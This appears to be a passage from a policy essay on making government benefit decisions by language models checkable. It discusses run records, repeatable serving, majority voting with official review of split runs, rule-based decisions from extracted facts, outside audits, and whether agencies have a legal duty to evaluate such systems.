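An agency could instead pay people in proportion to the probability that it had wronged them. Courts sometimes do something similar. In the English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman won damages because a theatre manager had deprived her of the chance to compete for an acting job, although nobody could say whether she would have got it.

Suppose the agency has refused 600 people with files like the man's, and 240 of them, or 40%, were each entitled to £3,600. Paying all 600 people £1,440 each would cost £864,000, the total the agency owes. But the 240 would each get £2,160 too little, and the other 360 would each get £1,440 they weren't owed. By law, a person either qualifies for the benefit or doesn't, so someone who qualifies can reasonably reject 40% of it. A lump sum also leaves the refusal in place, and the claimant may need the benefit for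 years.

The agency would also have to know that 40% of the 600 qualified, and rerunning the model wouldn't show that. The model might recommend an award in 40% of runs even if only 100 of the 600 qualified. The agency would then pay out £864,000 when it owed £360,000. Worse, if the agency based payments on how often reruns produced an award, a qualified person whom the model refused every time would get nothing.

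Proportional payment makes more sense for small sums, where a review would cost more than the mistake. The Australian apportionment scheme is similar, although it pays by the size of the debt rather than by an estimated probability. For a refused disability benefit, a fresh decision is worth the expense. The agency should make that decision without waiting for an application, because many of Robodebt's victims never registered even for money that required no proof.

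## Ways to make variable decisions checkable

An agency that has to reopen 100,000 files because it can't tell which ones its language model got wrong has already missed its cheapest options. It could have kept better records, made the model's runs repeatable, run each file several times or left less of the decision to the model. It could also have let outsiders test the system.

### Keeping a record of each run

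For each run, the agency would store the exact text the model received (including the agency's instructions), the model version, the settings, the full output and what the official did with it. If the provider withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the run, but a tribunal can still examine the record. A lawyer with the asylum transcript and the stored summary could show that the summary left out the visit to the brother's house.

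Records help most with proving an error and finding the people it affected. If one output relied on the assumption that a missing end date meant someone was still working, staff could search the other outputs for the same reasoning. Records can also help someone notice a problem. If they show that officials accept 998 of every 1,000 recommendations and spend under a minute on most of them, the review is probably a formality.

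Storing the records would cost little, since a 50-page interview transcript takes up about 150 kilobytes and 70,000 of them would need about 10 gigabytes. Protecting such sensitive material for years costs more, but the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short for a scheme like Robodebt, where people were asked about income from years earlier.

A record doesn't help claimants who can't get it, as Horizon's sub-postmasters found. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop on how people can contest automated government decisions, recommends that agencies should not let contractors use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. An agency has to settle this in the contract, before it buys the system.

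The US Social Security Administration used records to check its own staff and judges, whose decisions it could not rerun. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how analysts at the agency's Appeals Council, which reviews disability decisions, used to write free-form notes on a wide variety of forms. A new tool led them through structured questions, using a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision, and stored the answers as data. Staff could then see which errors were most common in each hearing office, and they looked closely at how individual judges had handled the evidence. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent, and they probably came from shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable result. However, reviewers vary too, so a judge whose decisions are often sent back may only have had stricter reviewers.

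### Making a run repeatable

Landau and colleagues go further and recommend requiring systems to give the same output for the same input when someone challenges a decision. For a language model, fixing the random seed is not enough, because other requests on the same server can still affect the arithmetic.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write the output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

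where x is the text, s the seed, M the model, D the hardware and serving software, T a set of fixed choices about how to do the arithmetic, and B whatever else the server is handling. The goal is for y to stay the same for every possible B. With one standard serving program, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%.

Removing this effect used to slow servers substantially. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's first version gave identical output in 1,000 runs but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. Xin and colleagues' system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. *BlockLock* (2026) proposes keeping the batch size and layout fixed so that the server can use its standard arithmetic routines.

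Repeatability mainly helps with proof, because an investigator can replay the run that produced a bad decision. But this works only while the agency can run the same model on the same software and type of processor, which it can't count on with a commercial service.

The main objection to repeatability is that it makes a random error consistent without correcting it. Suppose the agency fixes the seed for the man with chronic fatigue, whose file leads to refusal in 60 runs out of 100. If that seed gives a refusal, every replay will too, and an official may take the repetition as confirmation. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that a single fixed output hides both a model's uncertainty and its rare failures. They would rather keep the frequencies of different outputs stable than make every output identical.

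An agency can make a run replayable and still try other seeds. *CoRun* (2026) tested three models at temperature 0.6, where the output is normally random. With a recorded seed, each of the 32 prompts gave the same output whether the server processed it alone or with the others, though each output was at most eight tokens long. If an agency stored 100 seeds for the man's file, an auditor could reproduce the same 60 refusals and 40 awards. The agency should set the seeds by a published rule, for instance from the case number, so that staff can't keep trying seeds until they get the result they want.

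### Sending disagreements to an official

Running a file several times can reveal a doubtful case before a decision harms anyone. For example, the language model gets the £13,000 claimant's file wrong with probability 0.3. The agency runs the file five times, with a different seed each time.

| Wrong runs out of five | Chance | Result of a majority vote | If an official decides whenever runs disagree |
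|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | Right | Right, with no official involved |
| 1 or 2 | 66.9% | Right | Official decides |
| 3 or 4 | 16.1% | Wrong | Official decides |
| All 5 | 0.2% | Wrong | Wrong, with no official involved |

Taking the majority vote of five runs cuts the chance of a wrong refusal from 30% to about 16%, but the claimant gets the same letter whether the vote was three to two or unanimous. In more than 98% of the wrong majorities, at least one run got the case right, but that disagreement stays hidden unless the agency records the split. If the agency instead sends every split file to an official, a wrong refusal goes out without human review only 0.2% of the time. The official should see the reasons on both sides, because marking a file "refuse, by majority" encourages the official to agree.

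This method takes five times the computing and, for files like this one, requires an official's time in 83% of cases. Most files would need an official less often. In world B, where every file has a 2% chance of error, about 9,600 of the 100,000 files would produce a disagreement. A majority vote alone would reduce the 2,000 wrong decisions there to about eight, so voting works very well against rare errors. It works poorly for the man with chronic fatigue. Because a single run refuses him 60% of the time, the majority of five would refuse him 68% of the time, making a close case look more settled.

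Neither method catches an error that recurs on every run. Althoubi cites Ding's finding that GPT-4.1, now an old model, was wrong 48% of the time on a set of hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. Giving more weight to answers with higher apparent confidence doesn't solve this. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing so on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. For one model, a high answer probability was a sign of a correct answer with written reasoning off, but of a wrong answer with it on.

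### Letting the model read and a rule decide

An agency can also limit the language model to extracting facts from the documents, and use a written rule to determine the result. For the £13,000 claimant, the model would extract the amount earned and the start and end dates, and a formula would calculate the current weekly income.

If the model misses the September end date, the formula still produces a refusal, though another run might not. The error is as stochastic as before but much easier to see. If the letter lists the facts used, the claimant can point to the blank where the end date should be. Staff can search for other files with the same blank, fill in the dates and run the formula again. The arrangement helps at all four stages, provided the fault is in a fact the agency recorded.

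Leonelli (2026) proposes a more elaborate version, the Glassbox Framework, in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*. It replaces the written rule with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links facts and gives the probability of each one given the others. In an invented benefit claim, the language model reports with high confidence that the applicant is unemployed, but finds weak signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict, so the model rechecks only the evidence on income, such as bank statements. This time it finds no income, and the network puts the probability that the applicant is eligible at 87%. An applicant who disagrees can challenge a particular fact, such as the contribution record.

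The network weighs what the model extracts as evidence, which limits the damage from one bad reading. Suppose the network puts the applicant's chance of being unemployed at 50% before the model reads the file. If the model is four times as likely to report "unemployed" when this is true as when it is false, its report raises the probability to 80%, not 100%. But Leonelli says nobody yet has a sound general method for turning a language model's confidence into such ratios, and the framework is only a proposal.

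The model's readings can still vary between runs. On another run, it might confidently report no income the first time, and the network would have no conflict to flag. Some facts also don't fit the form. Whether the man can cook "reliably" depends on how often and how safely he can do it and how it affects him the next day, and a yes-or-no field would leave out most of that. The final 87% is also a problem because the law doesn't recognise someone as 87% eligible. The agency would have to choose a cut-off or send uncertain cases to an official.

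The rule or network can also be wrong, and then the error is replicable. Leonelli warns that a badly specified network would produce orderly but mistaken explanations, and that people might trust them more than a language model's bare answer. Experts would have to update the network whenever the law changed, which nobody did for Australia's automatic cancellations. Landau and colleagues recommend that a person contesting a decision should be able to present anything relevant to the legal test, even if the software has no place for it.

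### Checks from outside

None of these measures shows whether a decision is right when every run agrees and the rule looks sensible. Checking that requires comparing a sample of decisions with correct answers, and publishing the comparison makes bad results harder for an agency to ignore. The Home Office's spot checks on asylum summaries were a small step in this direction.

The US tax authority, the IRS, has checked the accuracy of its telephone advice for decades. Ho and colleagues report that it introduced the service in 1974, and that when congressional auditors tested it a few years later, about 87% of the answers were correct. The IRS objected to some of the auditors' later methods and started its own programme of test calls in 1988. It now records calls, reviews a random sample and publishes the accuracy rate, which is about nine in ten for questions of tax law. In 1989 it piloted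 software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but the auditors pointed out that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff used the software properly or at all. The White House budget office refused more money until the IRS did more tests.

Independent bodies can submit their own test cases. Ho and colleagues put three questions about unemployment benefits to chatbots in 25 states. Only 14 gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to bring, and six on whether someone who quits because of ill health can qualify. Five states' chatbots appeared to use generative AI. These did better, so the researchers asked them 11 harder questions. Indiana's and Mississippi's each got ten right, and South Dakota's got three. Florida's correctly explained that a claimant must have earned at least 1.5 times the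 wages of their best quarter, but then said that $7,000 was too little for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, when the threshold would be $4,500. A chatbot that used a formula for the arithmetic would not have made that mistake.

This audit was easy to run because anyone could use the chatbots. To test a system that decides claims, an outside body would need a legal right to submit invented files and would have to run each one many times. Either kind of check is likely to miss bias unless it covers enough people from each group, so agencies should also publish outcomes by group, as the DWP did for its advances model. Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor how often people challenge decisions and be ready to switch a system off if the rate is high. A low rate is much less informative, since few of Robodebt's victims reached a tribunal.

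Models trained on past audits can also help reviewers choose which files to read, but they may find some errors better than others. In *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*, Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022) trained seven models on 16 years of US Labor Department audits. All seven were relatively poor at spotting underpayments. Giving underpayments more weight helped the best model find them but made it worse at identifying overpayments and claims with no error. An agency that cared mainly about saving money would have little reason to accept that trade.

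### Is evaluation a legal duty?

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies already have to evaluate these systems. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is due depends on three things: what they stand to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. An agency that has never measured its error rate can't estimate the second, so it has no basis for calling its safeguards adequate. The argument applies especially well to language models, because nobody can work out a model's error rate by reading its instructions.

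Ho and colleagues take seriously the objection that agencies rarely measure their human staff this way, so a duty that applied only to AI would favour a bad status quo. State unemployment call centres have no comprehensive accuracy checks, and when researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021, fewer than 40% of those to unemployment agencies reached a person. Ho and colleagues propose measuring human performance too, matching the effort to the stakes, exempting small pilots from the full requirements, and concentrating on continuous monitoring instead of a large hurdle before launch. A tool that digitises forms might need only spot checks, while one that decides claims might need a randomised trial.

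They also concede that no statute or ruling explicitly imposes such a duty. And claimants can't learn from an error rate, however accurate, whether their own decisions were wrong, so evaluation can't replace appeals. But courts can order agencies to measure and report their performance. In a Missouri case about people who lost food benefits because they couldn't get through for an interview, a federal judge made the state report its average call waiting times and the share of refusals caused by missed interviews. A judge could similarly order an agency to report how often its language model gives different results for the same file.
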